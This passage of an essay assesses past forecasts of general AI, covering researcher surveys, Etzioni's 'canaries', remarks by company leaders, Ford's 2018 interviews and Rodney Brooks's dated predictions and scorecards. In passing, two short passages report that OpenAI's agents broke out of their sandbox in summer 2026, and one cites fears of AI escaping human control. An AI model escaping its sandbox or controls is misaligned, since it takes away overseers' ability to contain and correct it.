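The response rate fell from about 22% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Low response rates matter if the people who reply hold different opinions from those who do not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 edition against this concern. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question continued to the end, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment as everyone else, 5%.

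These checks deal better with people who are unusually worried about AI than with people who are unusually excited by it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)*, a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early. But Portfolio reports that the fourth edition probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals where the team found its names. Many people at those companies expect general AI soon, so their absence probably makes the dates too late. The fourth edition's results were also more than 18 months old when they appeared, a long time in a field where the forecast had moved by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023.

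AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are very reliable. Its better argument for publishing them is that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about catastrophe, and that a survey can test claims about researchers' opinions even if it cannot predict when general AI will arrive.

### The dismissals beside the typical researcher

Etzioni's view on timing was close to the middle of the field, since most researchers in 2016 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Ng's "hundreds or thousands of years" for general intelligence was far longer than the combined forecast for when machines could do every task, and even "hundreds" was longer than the forecast for every occupation. Some respondents also thought high-level machine intelligence was unlikely this century, but Ng's timescale was not the consensus.

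The 2016 survey also asked whether worry was premature, and on this question the famous dismissals were closer to typical opinion. The team showed respondents Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pursue goals its makers did not want. According to Slate Star Codex, 70% thought the argument pointed to a real problem of at least moderate importance, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. The typical respondent therefore shared Ng's preference for other work but not his view that the danger was a phantom.

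Among the same respondents, 47% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and only 11% wanted it to give less. This seems to conflict with the 63%, though a person could want more work on AI safety in general and still think that research on the goals of very advanced machines should wait. By the end of 2024, according to Portfolio, 72% wanted more safety research. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, had risen from 5% in 2023 to 10%. Etzioni's headline would have been wrong by then, since about half of the respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance.

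Wording affects answers about danger as well as dates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how the 2023 edition framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts replies that it asked about such outcomes in four versions, with medians of 5% or 10%, but all four mentioned extinction. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk first. Both results can be true, because a person may think that disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more from day to day about deepfakes. The surveys undermine the claim that researchers are unconcerned, but they don't show that most researchers want to stop developing AI. In the 2024 edition, 34% said that faster development of AI would make them most optimistic about the following five years, 34% said slower, and 29% preferred the current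 speed.

The 2016 questions covered dates and risk, but not whether deep learning could reach general AI. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 included a similar question, and 52.4% of the 103 researchers said that general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. About 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be. Ng's 2015 opinion that human-level AI needed significantly different algorithms is thus still common. Yet in the same poll, 22.3% said that general AI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 12.7% put superintelligence more than 25 years away, compared with 67.5% of Etzioni's Fellows. The poll was small and its respondents were not senior Fellows, so the size of the change is uncertain, but it is probably too large to be explained by wording alone.

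### Canaries

Etzioni returned to the subject in February 2020 in an MIT Technology Review article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization". He proposed watching for warning signs, which he called canaries, after the birds miners carried to detect poisonous gas. This was a better argument than the poll because it gave people signs to look for instead of a distant date to rely on.

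Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, lists four canaries, or early warning signs, that Etzioni proposed. One was the automatic formulation of learning problems, in which a program decides what to learn and how to set up the training, work that people normally do. Two others were fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. The last was success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Etzioni had in mind puzzles such as Winograd schemas, where a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to tell that "it" is the trophy. Etzioni thought that the full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning.

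*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that Etzioni was guessing the order in which future technologies would arrive, which made him as speculative as the people he criticised. It cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay arguing that general AI would have no fire alarm, meaning no event that makes everyone agree it is time to act. The objection about order is serious. Miners knew from experience that canaries were more sensitive to gas than they were, but nobody has experience of general AI, so nobody knows whether AI doctors will come twenty years before it or two years after.

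Englander found the same list reassuring in one way, because engineers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before self-driving cars and AI doctors could come into general use. He thought it was a separate question whether those solutions would work for general AI. A car that reliably stops for pedestrians has been tested on millions of them, but engineers might have no chance to correct the machine Bostrom feared after one serious failure.

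Progress on Etzioni's canaries has been uneven since 2020. Language models now do well on Winograd schemas, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, though cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere. Doctors use AI, but it has not replaced them. The canary about learning problems is the hardest to judge. In 2023, Grace's respondents gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to fine-tune a language model by itself by 2028, which would be a large part of what Etzioni described. He had not said how many of these warning signs had to appear, or how fully, before people should worry, so readers of his list could now reach opposite conclusions.

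Etzioni's earlier objection, that an intelligent machine need not act on its own, is also somewhat weaker now. In a 2026 GeekWire interview about AI agents, he described his frustration when ChatGPT told him what to do on his computer instead of doing it for him. He asked it whether it worked for him or he worked for it. He thought that closing the gap between talking and acting defined the present stage of the technology. Users reasonably want this, which is why companies build systems that act.

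In October 2026 Etzioni debated Max Tegmark in a video for the New York Post. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether that summer's breakout by OpenAI's agents was due to rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies will not succeed in regulating themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Limiting access in this way is an old rule of computer security, and it reduces the damage from a breakout in either case.

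## Company research heads and Martin Ford's 2018 interviews

Few people outside the field read surveys of AI researchers. Most heard about AI from the heads of technology companies, who seldom gave dates for general AI.

### Zuckerberg, Musk and Giannandrea

On 23 July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, answered questions on a live video. A viewer who had watched an interview with Elon Musk asked about Musk's fear of AI, Clifford reported in the South China Morning Post. Zuckerberg said he was "really optimistic". He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and in some ways he thought doing so was "pretty irresponsible".

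Musk had told a meeting of American state governors that month that AI was "the greatest risk". That Tuesday he replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about AI and that "his understanding of the subject is limited." The same day, Zuckerberg mentioned a Facebook AI paper that had just won an award at a computer vision conference. Fortune (2017) interpreted this as a hint to Musk that Zuckerberg knew more than Musk had suggested.

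The exchange between Zuckerberg and Musk made headlines, but it contains almost no argument. Zuckerberg gave no date and did not name anything machines would be unable to do, so his remark cannot turn out right or wrong. He objected to the effect of alarming people. Neither an award for a computer vision paper nor Musk's opinion of Zuckerberg bears on whether people could control a superintelligence.

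In September 2017, John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, told the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco that there was a "huge amount of unwarranted hype around AI" and that he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse". He also called it "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" to leap to the idea that somebody would produce a superhuman intelligence (Fortune, 2017). According to Inverse, he objected because people who don't understand the technology become very concerned instead of looking at its benefits. *Meet Apple’s new SVP for ML and AI* (Peters, 2018) transcribes more of the talk, in which he says that computers are powerful but "pretty dumb" and that some people are unreasonably concerned about the "imminent arrival" of general AI.

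"Imminent" is the closest he came to giving a date. If he meant within a few years of 2017, he was right, though Bostrom's argument didn't depend on an early date.

### Kai-Fu Lee's count of breakthroughs

Kai-Fu Lee founded Microsoft's research laboratory in China and ran Google's business there before becoming an investor in AI companies. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he wrote that there were no known algorithms for general AI and no clear engineering route to it. He estimated that it was "many decades, if not centuries" away and thought people might never achieve it. AI and Faith's review of the book, also titled *AI Superpowers*, reproduces the passage containing these predictions.

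He explained the long wait on The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, late that year. General AI probably needed another 10 to 20 breakthroughs, he said, and in the 62 years since the field began there had been only one, deep learning. Ten breakthroughs in 20 years would be "optimistic but unlikely", and in 100 years "possible, but who knows". He declined to give a timeline, and said that anyone who did was trying to sell a book, too optimistic or ignorant of AI. (He was promoting a book at the time, and "many decades, if not centuries" is a timeline, if a vague one.)

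At one breakthrough in 62 years, ten would take 620 years, so Lee was already assuming that the field would speed up a great deal when he forecast 100. But a single event is a very poor basis for estimating a rate. The count also depends on what people recognise as a breakthrough at the time. Lee said there had been none since deep learning, yet researchers had published the transformer more than a year before the interview. In 2018 it was far from obvious how much would come of it, which is a reason to distrust forecasts based on counting breakthroughs.

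In the same interview, Lee recalled that experts had said a program able to beat the best Go players was at least 20 years away, and then AlphaGo did it. The example counts against his own forecast, but he did not ask whether experts might be making the same mistake about general AI. One reason to think they were not is that Go suited deep learning unusually well. Lee said the method worked best with a huge amount of data from a single domain, labelled with a simple outcome such as winning or losing. That description fit the systems his firm invested in, but not the language models that followed.

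Lee also set a demanding standard for general AI. *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, his undated essay from the same period, describes it as having common sense, creativity and planning, as well as "self-awareness, feelings, and desires". He did not expect the necessary breakthroughs for a hundred years, "if ever". A machine without feelings would not meet this standard, even though it could do every job in an office and could be dangerous in the way Bostrom described.

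### Twenty-three interviews

Martin Ford, a futurist who had written a book about automation and unemployment, interviewed 23 prominent people in the field between February and August 2018, including Ng, Etzioni, Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Bostrom and Russell. Ford let each of them revise the edited transcript, so the answers are more considered than offhand remarks. He published the interviews that November in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), partly, he explains, because newspapers had mixed careful analysis with hype and fear.

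Jeff Dean, who directed AI research at Google, told Martin Ford that engineers typically collected labelled data for one problem and trained a model that could do nothing else. Dean wanted a single model that could do hundreds of thousands of things and use what it had learned to pick up the next one from a few examples. He said this would take very large computers, which was partly why Google was designing its own chips. His description broadly fits the large language models that came later. Dean presented it as a research aim, while other people cited the limits of deep learning as reasons to expect a long wait.

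Dean was "not as worried" about superintelligence as Bostrom was, because he thought researchers could shape how society used their systems and the results would be fantastic "as long as we make good choices". Bostrom, however, feared that people would lose the ability to choose. Dean accepted a role for regulation if experts informed it, and wanted governments to prepare for changes in employment.

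Ford asked each interviewee in which year there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Five declined to guess. Of the 18 who answered, 16 asked him to keep their guesses anonymous. The two who spoke on the record gave the earliest and latest answers. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor then working on language at Google, said 2029. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had published his own dated predictions in January 2018, said 2200. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines in 2029 to be only as smart as a mouse.

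| Guesses for a 50% chance | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 2029, 2036, 2038, 2040 | 4 |
| 2068 (three people), 2080, 2088, 2098 (two people) | 7 |
| 2118 | 3 |
| 2168 (two people), 2188, 2200 | 4 |

Ford reported a mean of 2099, an average wait of about 81 years from 2018. The 18 waits ranged from Kurzweil's 11 years to Brooks's 182. The median guess was 2093, halfway between the ninth (2088) and the tenth (2098).

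A very distant guess raises the mean in proportion to its distance, but it affects the median only by falling in the later half. If Brooks had said 3000, the mean would have jumped to 2144 and the median would have stayed at 2093. If the four people with the latest guesses had said 2118 instead, the mean would have been 2085, or 14 years earlier. But four others guessed 2040 or earlier, at least 28 years before anyone else. Their guesses largely offset the latest ones, so the mean is only six years later than the median. Ford's result does not depend on a few pessimists, since 14 of the 18 guessed 2068 or later.

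Five of the 23 people Ford interviewed declined to guess a year. The median for all 23 would be 2118 if those five privately expected general AI after that year or never, and 2068 if they all expected it before 2068. The guesses are also less precise than they look, since eight of the 18 were exactly 50, 100 or 150 years from 2018. Ford did not define human-level AI in his question either, so Kurzweil and Brooks may have been predicting different things.

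Ford noted that his group was more pessimistic than respondents in most surveys. AI Impacts lists two larger surveys from about the same time, with 50% dates of 2074 and 2059. All 18 of Ford's dates are still in the future. Only four come before 2042, the latest forecast from Grace's survey for machines that can do every task.

### Whether they had a reason to say so

Zuckerberg, Giannandrea and Lee all worked for businesses that made money from AI. Facebook was one of Silicon Valley's largest investors in AI, and Lee's firm had invested in an app that used it to approve loans. Public fear might have led voters to demand regulation and driven customers away, so all three men had a commercial reason to calm people, whether or not they believed what they were saying.

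People usually defend these leaders by saying they knew the systems best. This is true of Giannandrea and Lee but less so of Zuckerberg, who ran his company and didn't do the research. Knowing a system well also mainly helps a person see what it can't do now, as with the Go experts in Lee's story, who knew their programs very well.

A better defence is that people without the motive said much the same. *Beware the Hype of Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2017) describes a June 2017 panel on which Michael Jordan, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, complained of "way too much hype". Etzioni's Fellows and most of Ford's interviewees answered anonymously, so they could not calm the public under their own names, and they too put advanced AI far away. Universities and companies were not wholly separate, since seven of Ford's 23 interviewees had worked for Google or its parent company, Alphabet.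 But one of the seven, Kurzweil, gave the earliest date of all. Alphabet also owned DeepMind, which Ford called the largest and best-funded effort aimed at general AI. In 2019 Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, warned that the field would hit a wall, which did not help sell its products.

The company leaders were probably sincere about timing, and their views on it were certainly not unusual. But in calling worry irresponsible, they went further than most of the researchers in Grace's 2016 survey would have, since most of those researchers thought Russell's argument pointed to a real problem. If commercial interest affected anything, it was probably the leaders' scolding tone, most likely in Zuckerberg's case, because he offered so little else. Commercial interest explains Lee's position much less well. He promised there was "no danger" of robots taking over, but in the same essay he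 warned that AI would replace half of human jobs, which an investor trying to soothe the public would have left out.

Ng now accuses companies that warn of AI disaster of commercial self-interest, the same charge once made against those who played down the danger. Musk was also running companies that used AI when he raised the alarm in 2017. Commercial incentives can explain both reassurance and alarm, so they don't help much in deciding who was right.

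### From centuries to about 2030

Lee has changed his mind more than anyone else here. In 2020 he told Project Syndicate that superintelligence was not possible with current technology, and repeated his point about algorithms and engineering routes almost word for word. By December 2024 he was running 01.AI, which builds language models. *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (Sun, 2024) reports that he called the research group Epoch AI's estimate of around 2030 for general AI "quite reliable". He now had a commercial reason to sound optimistic. But in the same interview he said that adding more chips was bringing smaller gains, and that his researchers were not to attempt overly ambitious experiments in general AI.

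Part of the change in Lee's view comes from a different definition of general AI. According to AI News, he told a TED conference on AI that it means doing 90% of tasks better than 90% of people. This is a much easier standard to meet than the one in his essay, and it leaves out feelings and desires. He still thinks machines lack something. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he said AI had no "right brain", meaning intuition and creativity, and could never have come up with the iPhone or ChatGPT. The new definition doesn't explain the whole change, because in 2018 he also thought the field was ten or more breakthroughs short of general AI.

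Lee no longer dismisses the danger as fiction. In a February 2026 dialogue, published by the Global AI Innovation Governance Center as *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), he discussed Hinton's concern that AI could escape human control. He recommended treating it as a safety engineering problem, using systems that people can explain and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach), rather than "lingering in fear". OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox that summer, which showed how hard it is to build a secure one.

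In the post that Common Dreams covered, Alexandr Wang, the AI chief of Facebook's parent company, Meta, also warned that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than they are. He asked the industry to rethink the assumption that such a machine is inevitable, and said nobody should be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang also believes that a good outcome is possible, so he may share Zuckerberg's optimism, but in 2017 Zuckerberg would probably have considered this post a doomsday scenario.

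On 2 December 2026, in a recorded interview for a conference in Macau, Lee said that losing 40% of jobs would be "a very conservative estimate". *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes him admitting that language models and agents had improved faster than he predicted. In 2018 he had thought that AI would be able to automate close to half of American jobs within ten to twenty years, already one of the more alarming forecasts of the time.

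## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions of January 2018

Of the 18 people who gave Martin Ford a year for human-level AI, Rodney Brooks chose the latest, 2200. Almost no one alive today will be able to check that prediction. On 1 January 2018, before Ford's interviews began, Brooks had posted much nearer-term predictions on his blog. The predictions were in three tables, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and he promised to review their accuracy every New Year's Day until 2050.

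Brooks, a roboticist, joined MIT's faculty in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and then ran its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded iRobot, which sells robot vacuum cleaners, and two later companies, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI.

Brooks was annoyed that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics could make wild predictions about AI and face no consequences for being wrong. He dated his own so that people could hold him to them. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, added that he had wanted to slow down what he saw as "irrational exuberance", which included fears, such as truck drivers soon losing their jobs, as well as hopes, such as a refuge on Mars. He stopped at 2050 because he would be 95 by then and probably too tired to argue.

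### What NET, BY and NIML commit him to

Brooks used three kinds of date. NET 2030 means "no earlier than" 2030, BY 2030 means the event will have happened by then, and NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date.

A reader from the forecasting site Metaculus asked Brooks whether he gave each event a 50% chance of happening by its date. Brooks answered that he was "100% sure" that nothing labelled NET would happen before its year. A NET date therefore differs from the survey dates, which mark an even chance, because NET 2048 would be correct even if the event happened in 2500 or never.

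A NET date is easy to get right if the forecaster picks an early enough year. "No earlier than 2019" would have been a safe but worthless prediction for a city on Mars. Brooks's dates are useful because other people expected many of these things much sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reports that Elon Musk had predicted a fully autonomous Tesla for 2018, the year Brooks's tables appeared.

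Brooks also tried to define each event precisely, though he admitted this was almost impossible. He had recently tweeted that people last got to the Moon and back without AI or machine learning. Someone claimed in a popular reply that Kalman filtering, a method used to track the spacecraft, was itself machine learning. Brooks disagreed, because the method estimates something from noisy readings and keeps nothing it could apply to a later problem. He expected similar arguments over his predictions, with people insisting that things had already happened. But when a reader asked what test would show that a robot hand was dexterous, he joked that he would know when he shook hands with it. Although the dates were fixed, Brooks's own judgement was the only way to decide whether several of the events had happened.

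### The fourteen predictions about robots and AI

| Subject | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning's reputation | Academics grumble about its limits | BY 2017 |
| | The technical press reports its limits, and those of reinforcement learning in games | BY 2018 |
| | The popular press runs stories that its era is over | BY 2020 |
| | Investors realise that they need more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 |
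| The direction of the field | People generally agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 |
| | The press and researchers stop treating the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics as measures of progress | NET 2022 |
| Household and care robots | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 |
| | A robot can get around almost any US home | Laboratory NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 |
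| | A robot gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 |
| | A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025, in use NET 2028 |
| Conversation | An agent keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023, in use 2025 |
| Animal and human minds | An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 |
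| | A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 |
| | A robot has any real idea of its own existence, or understands people as a six-year-old does | NIML |

The first prediction could not fail, since 2017 was over and Brooks noted that the grumbling had already begun. The others about deep learning's reputation concern what people would say about the method, not what it could do. Yann LeCun objected in the comments that Brooks should have written "supervised learning" throughout. He said deep learning was a general idea, like the heat engine, and would outlive any one version of it, such as the steam engine. Brooks replied that he expected the hype to burst but the techniques to stay useful. The phrase "the era of Deep Learning is over" is therefore easy to misread as a prediction that deep learning would stop working.

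Brooks expected the next big thing to come from research that was already under way and published. He also thought that AI would need "thousands" of techniques as successful as deep learning before it became general. Kai-Fu Lee's estimate was 10 to 20 breakthroughs, so Brooks was far more pessimistic, although neither man explained how he arrived at his number.

Brooks dated the robots later than the conversational agent because he thought getting around a cluttered house, which people find easy, was still very hard for machines. He had seen no improvement in widely used robot hands in 40 years. He expected an agent that could hold a conversation to spread quickly once it worked, because millions of people already had a smart speaker to run it on.

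One reader thought Brooks had put the dog and the hand in the wrong order, because dogs evolved many millions of years before human hands and need much less brain. The reader also pointed out that the robot only had to *seem* like a dog, and expected pet-like robots within five years. Brooks answered that two "no earlier than" dates don't determine which comes first, and that he expected more money to go into hands than into "dogness". The dog prediction does depend heavily on "seems", since some owners might call a robot faithful long before Brooks would.

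The last prediction is even harder to judge. Language models can discuss what a character in a story believes, which looks like part of a six-year-old's understanding of people, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine has a "real idea" of anything.

Below the table, Brooks made the broader forecast that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people do, and that there would be "point solutions" (separate systems for separate tasks) for a long time. He put the field less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, but admitted that he had made the percentage up. The forecast about point solutions has held up well for robots but badly for text, since a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions on almost any subject.

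### Why he expected everything to take so long

Brooks ranked new technologies by how much of the necessary engineering already existed. Electric cars were relatively easy because manufacturers had been making brakes, seats and windscreen wipers for a century. Reusable rockets were easier than they looked because engineers could draw on 75 years of experience with liquid-fuelled rockets. The hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through near-airless tubes, had almost no existing engineering to build on, so he marked it NIML ("not in my lifetime"). He held that anything nobody had yet shown in a laboratory was "a long, long way off", and that anything that existed only as a prototype was still a long way off. A technology already in wide use that needed only gradual improvement might arrive fairly soon, if people wanted it.

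Even Brooks's rules were too optimistic in some cases. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet in 1996 because they expected the old one to run out of addresses. By his rules, everyone would have adopted it by about 2010, but the old one still carried 99% of traffic in 2014.

Brooks (2017) had explained much of his thinking about AI four months earlier, in an essay on seven errors that lead to bad predictions. MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* is a version of the same essay. He was responding partly to a news story in which robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, and the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from 1 million to 50,000. Brooks knew of no robots doing that work. (A reader mentioned robot lawnmowers, and he replied that mowing a garden at home was very different from commercial groundskeeping.)

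The first error is to overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. GPS was nearly cancelled several times before it became indispensable, and Brooks expected AI to follow a similar course. The second is to treat a future machine as magic, with no limits, so that no argument can count against it. The fourth concerns words such as "learn" and "play", which describe many abilities in people but usually only one in a machine. The sixth is to imagine, as Hollywood films do, that a superintelligence arrives in a world where nothing else has changed.

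### Performance and competence

The third error, mistaking performance for competence, matters most for predictions about general AI. If a stranger says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the stranger also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far people can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. In 2017 a program could label the photograph correctly but could not answer any of these questions. Anyone who judged the program as they would judge a person would greatly overestimate its abilities.

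This was an excellent warning in 2017. The Frisbee example is now out of date, because language models that accept pictures can answer all of those questions, but the principle still holds. A model that passes a law exam may still be a poor lawyer, since the exam is a good test of people partly because those who pass it can usually do other things too. But the error shows only that one impressive performance is weak evidence that general AI is near. It gives no reason to think that general AI is far away, and good performance on thousands of different tasks is much better evidence of competence than labeling photographs.

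In the same essay, Brooks wrote that no existing program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He took this to show how far machines were from improving their own code. Language models now write and correct programs much longer than a page. Brooks was right about the programs of 2017 but wrong to infer from their weakness that machines had far to go.

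The fifth error Brooks described is assuming that steady doubling will continue. Between 2003 and 2007 the memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 to 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have given it about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, when the best iPhone had 256. The doubling stopped because 160 gigabytes already held all the music any reasonable person owned. Brooks argued that AI had even less reason to follow a curve, since deep learning was "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years and nobody had seen coming. He is right that no law determines how often such events happen, but that is hard to reconcile with being 100% sure of a date.

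### Slow factories and fast software

The seventh error on Brooks's list is expecting new technology to spread quickly. The US Air Force expected to fly its B-52 bombers, the newest of them built in 1963, until at least 2040. New factories still used controllers designed in 1968 to imitate electrical relays, and Tesla was advertising for technicians who understood them. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a van drive itself along a motorway for 20 kilometres at 90 kilometres an hour. Thirty years later nobody was selling self-driving cars, and Brooks thought real deployment might take 40 to 60 years from that first drive.

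He labelled each error with the kinds of prediction it damaged most. For this one he listed runaway self-improvement, machines with the wrong goals and evil machines, but not general AI. This makes sense because slow factories delay an invention's effects, but not necessarily the invention itself. He also noted that software companies can release new code almost for free. A program that people use through the phones and computers they already own can therefore spread much faster than a robot.

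Brooks also cited slow deployment in replying to people who worried about a superintelligence that turns the world into paper clips. He wrote that workers would be arranging physical wiring in factories for decades, so no machine could simply take over. He added that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing problems for people. The wiring is a real obstacle, at least for a time. The second point is much weaker, because Bostrom's machine could understand that it was causing problems and carry on anyway.

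### Yardsticks taken from children

Brooks then turned to what researchers would have to achieve, publishing a four-part essay on superintelligence in July 2018. In the first part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he wondered whether people might simply not be intelligent enough to build a machine as intelligent as themselves, as is surely true of every other animal. The third, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, lists seven abilities that AI at the time could hardly manage at all, ordered from fairly concrete to speculative. The final part, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*, has four "pseudo goals" based on what children can do.

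Brooks had measured machines against children for years. While he was running the MIT laboratory, he told The Scientist, in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, that he wanted robots with the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, who can tie her own shoelaces, and the object recognition of a toddler, who knows a cup is a cup even if its size or shape changes. He also wanted machines to match a two-year-old at recognising unfamiliar kinds of shoe, and a four-year-old at holding a conversation in complete clauses.

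Children's abilities are a useful test of AI because adults take them for granted and tend to measure AI by chess or exams instead. But the age at which children gain an ability does not tell us how hard it is for a machine, and machines have not gained abilities in the same order as children. Language models converse better than any four-year-old and can answer university exam questions, yet no robot on sale is as dexterous as a six-year-old.

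### From delayed cars to delayed general AI

By 2019 the car industry was missing its own deadlines. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had committed to a driverless taxi service in Phoenix by the end of 2018. The service covered only part of the city, took only approved passengers and kept safety drivers behind the wheel, according to the Star Tribune's *So where are all those driverless cars?* Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, now said driverless cars would join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years".

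That May, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks used Urmson's estimate to argue that general AI was also decades away. He reasoned that a machine with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive a car, since people can, while a self-driving car doesn't need general intelligence. Driving is only one of the abilities general AI must have, so general AI cannot arrive before a machine that can drive anywhere. If that machine is 30 to 50 years away, general AI will not come before 2049 and may come much later.

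The logic is sound, but it does not by itself support Brooks's conclusion that Ford's interviewees were, on average, wildly optimistic. Their average guess was 2099, 30 years after the end of Urmson's range. The argument conflicts with the four guesses of 2040 or earlier, but hardly at all with the other 14. To call 2099 optimistic, Brooks also had to rely on his belief that driving is a "very low bound", meaning that everything else would take far longer. He and the optimists disagreed about that belief.

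The estimate is also doubtful as a date for the technology. A reader posted other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale driverless services within five years and a gradual spread over the following 30 to 50. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant cars that could drive anywhere, and that the early services would run only in limited areas. Both readings are possible, but "integrated onto our roads" sounds more like deployment than invention, and only the date of invention limits when general AI can arrive. Brooks (2026) himself warns in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that research, hype and large-scale deployment move at very different speeds, and that many people wrongly assume they are all the same.

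The argument depends most on the definition of general AI. Another reader asked whether general AI would need to drive at all, arguing that driving is more reflex than reasoning. Brooks answered that a machine that couldn't learn to drive would be less general than a person, and so would not be general AI. That is a fair use of the term. But a machine that could do all the work of a research laboratory would still change the world even if it couldn't drive, and Brooks's argument does not include a date for such a machine.

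Such a machine might shorten the wait for self-driving cars by doing some of the engineering, while Urmson was presumably imagining decades of work by people.

Progress since 2019 has been as uneven as this distinction suggests. Brooks reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in mid-2026, that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around ordinary cluttered homes, or one that could reliably help an elderly person with even a single task such as washing. He has some authority on home robots, since a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff still tell the cars what to do when the software cannot resolve a situation. Over the same years, language models went from curiosities to tools that many people use at work, so slow progress in robotics was a poor guide to progress in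 language and programming.

Brooks never meant his own dates for general AI as careful estimates. In Axios' *Robots overhyped, overfeared* he says only that AI might become powerful "in hundreds of years". By 2019 he wished he had told Ford 2300, and he explained in the comments that he had chosen 2300 to show the "absolute inanity" of dating our understanding of intelligence.

Brooks still thinks self-driving cars are a good comparison. In 2024 he wrote that the confidence about them in 2018 had been much like the confidence in 2023 that ChatGPT was a step towards general AI. The comparison works best for jobs in which rare mistakes do serious harm. Self-driving cars handled ordinary traffic long before they could cope with unusual cases, and an AI agent with access to a company's accounts may face the same delay. A program that drafts letters can be wrong quite often and still be useful,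 because somebody reads each letter before it goes out.

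## Brooks's yearly scoring of his own predictions

Brooks published the first of his promised reviews on 1 January 2019. He copied the three tables, corrected one typo, and added a column for comments on each prediction as its date arrived. He has posted a scorecard every New Year's Day since, bringing the total to eight by 2026, and published a further post in mid-2026.

### Green, red and blue

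In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) marks a date green if he was accurate, red if the event came sooner than he predicted (he was too pessimistic), and blue if it came later (he was too optimistic). "BY 2018" turns green if the event happened by the end of 2018, and "NET 2019" (no earlier than 2019) turns green if it did not. He started with five greens and joked that there was "only one direction to go from here". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), the three tables had 14 greens, one red and their first blue.

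A "no earlier than" (NET) or "not in my lifetime" (NIML) prediction can fail only if the event comes early. The fourteen AI rows contain 20 predictions, because some rows have several. Thirteen of these are NET and one is NIML, so 14 of the 20 would have come out green even if all AI research had stopped on the day Brooks posted the tables.

Brooks saw the problem and used a paler blue for "no earlier than" (NET) dates that he had marked green years earlier but whose event still had not happened. He first used it in 2022, for his prediction that a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021. Nobody seemed to be working on one. The remedy is sensible, but he set no rule for how many years must pass before he applies it.

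### What the press and investors thought

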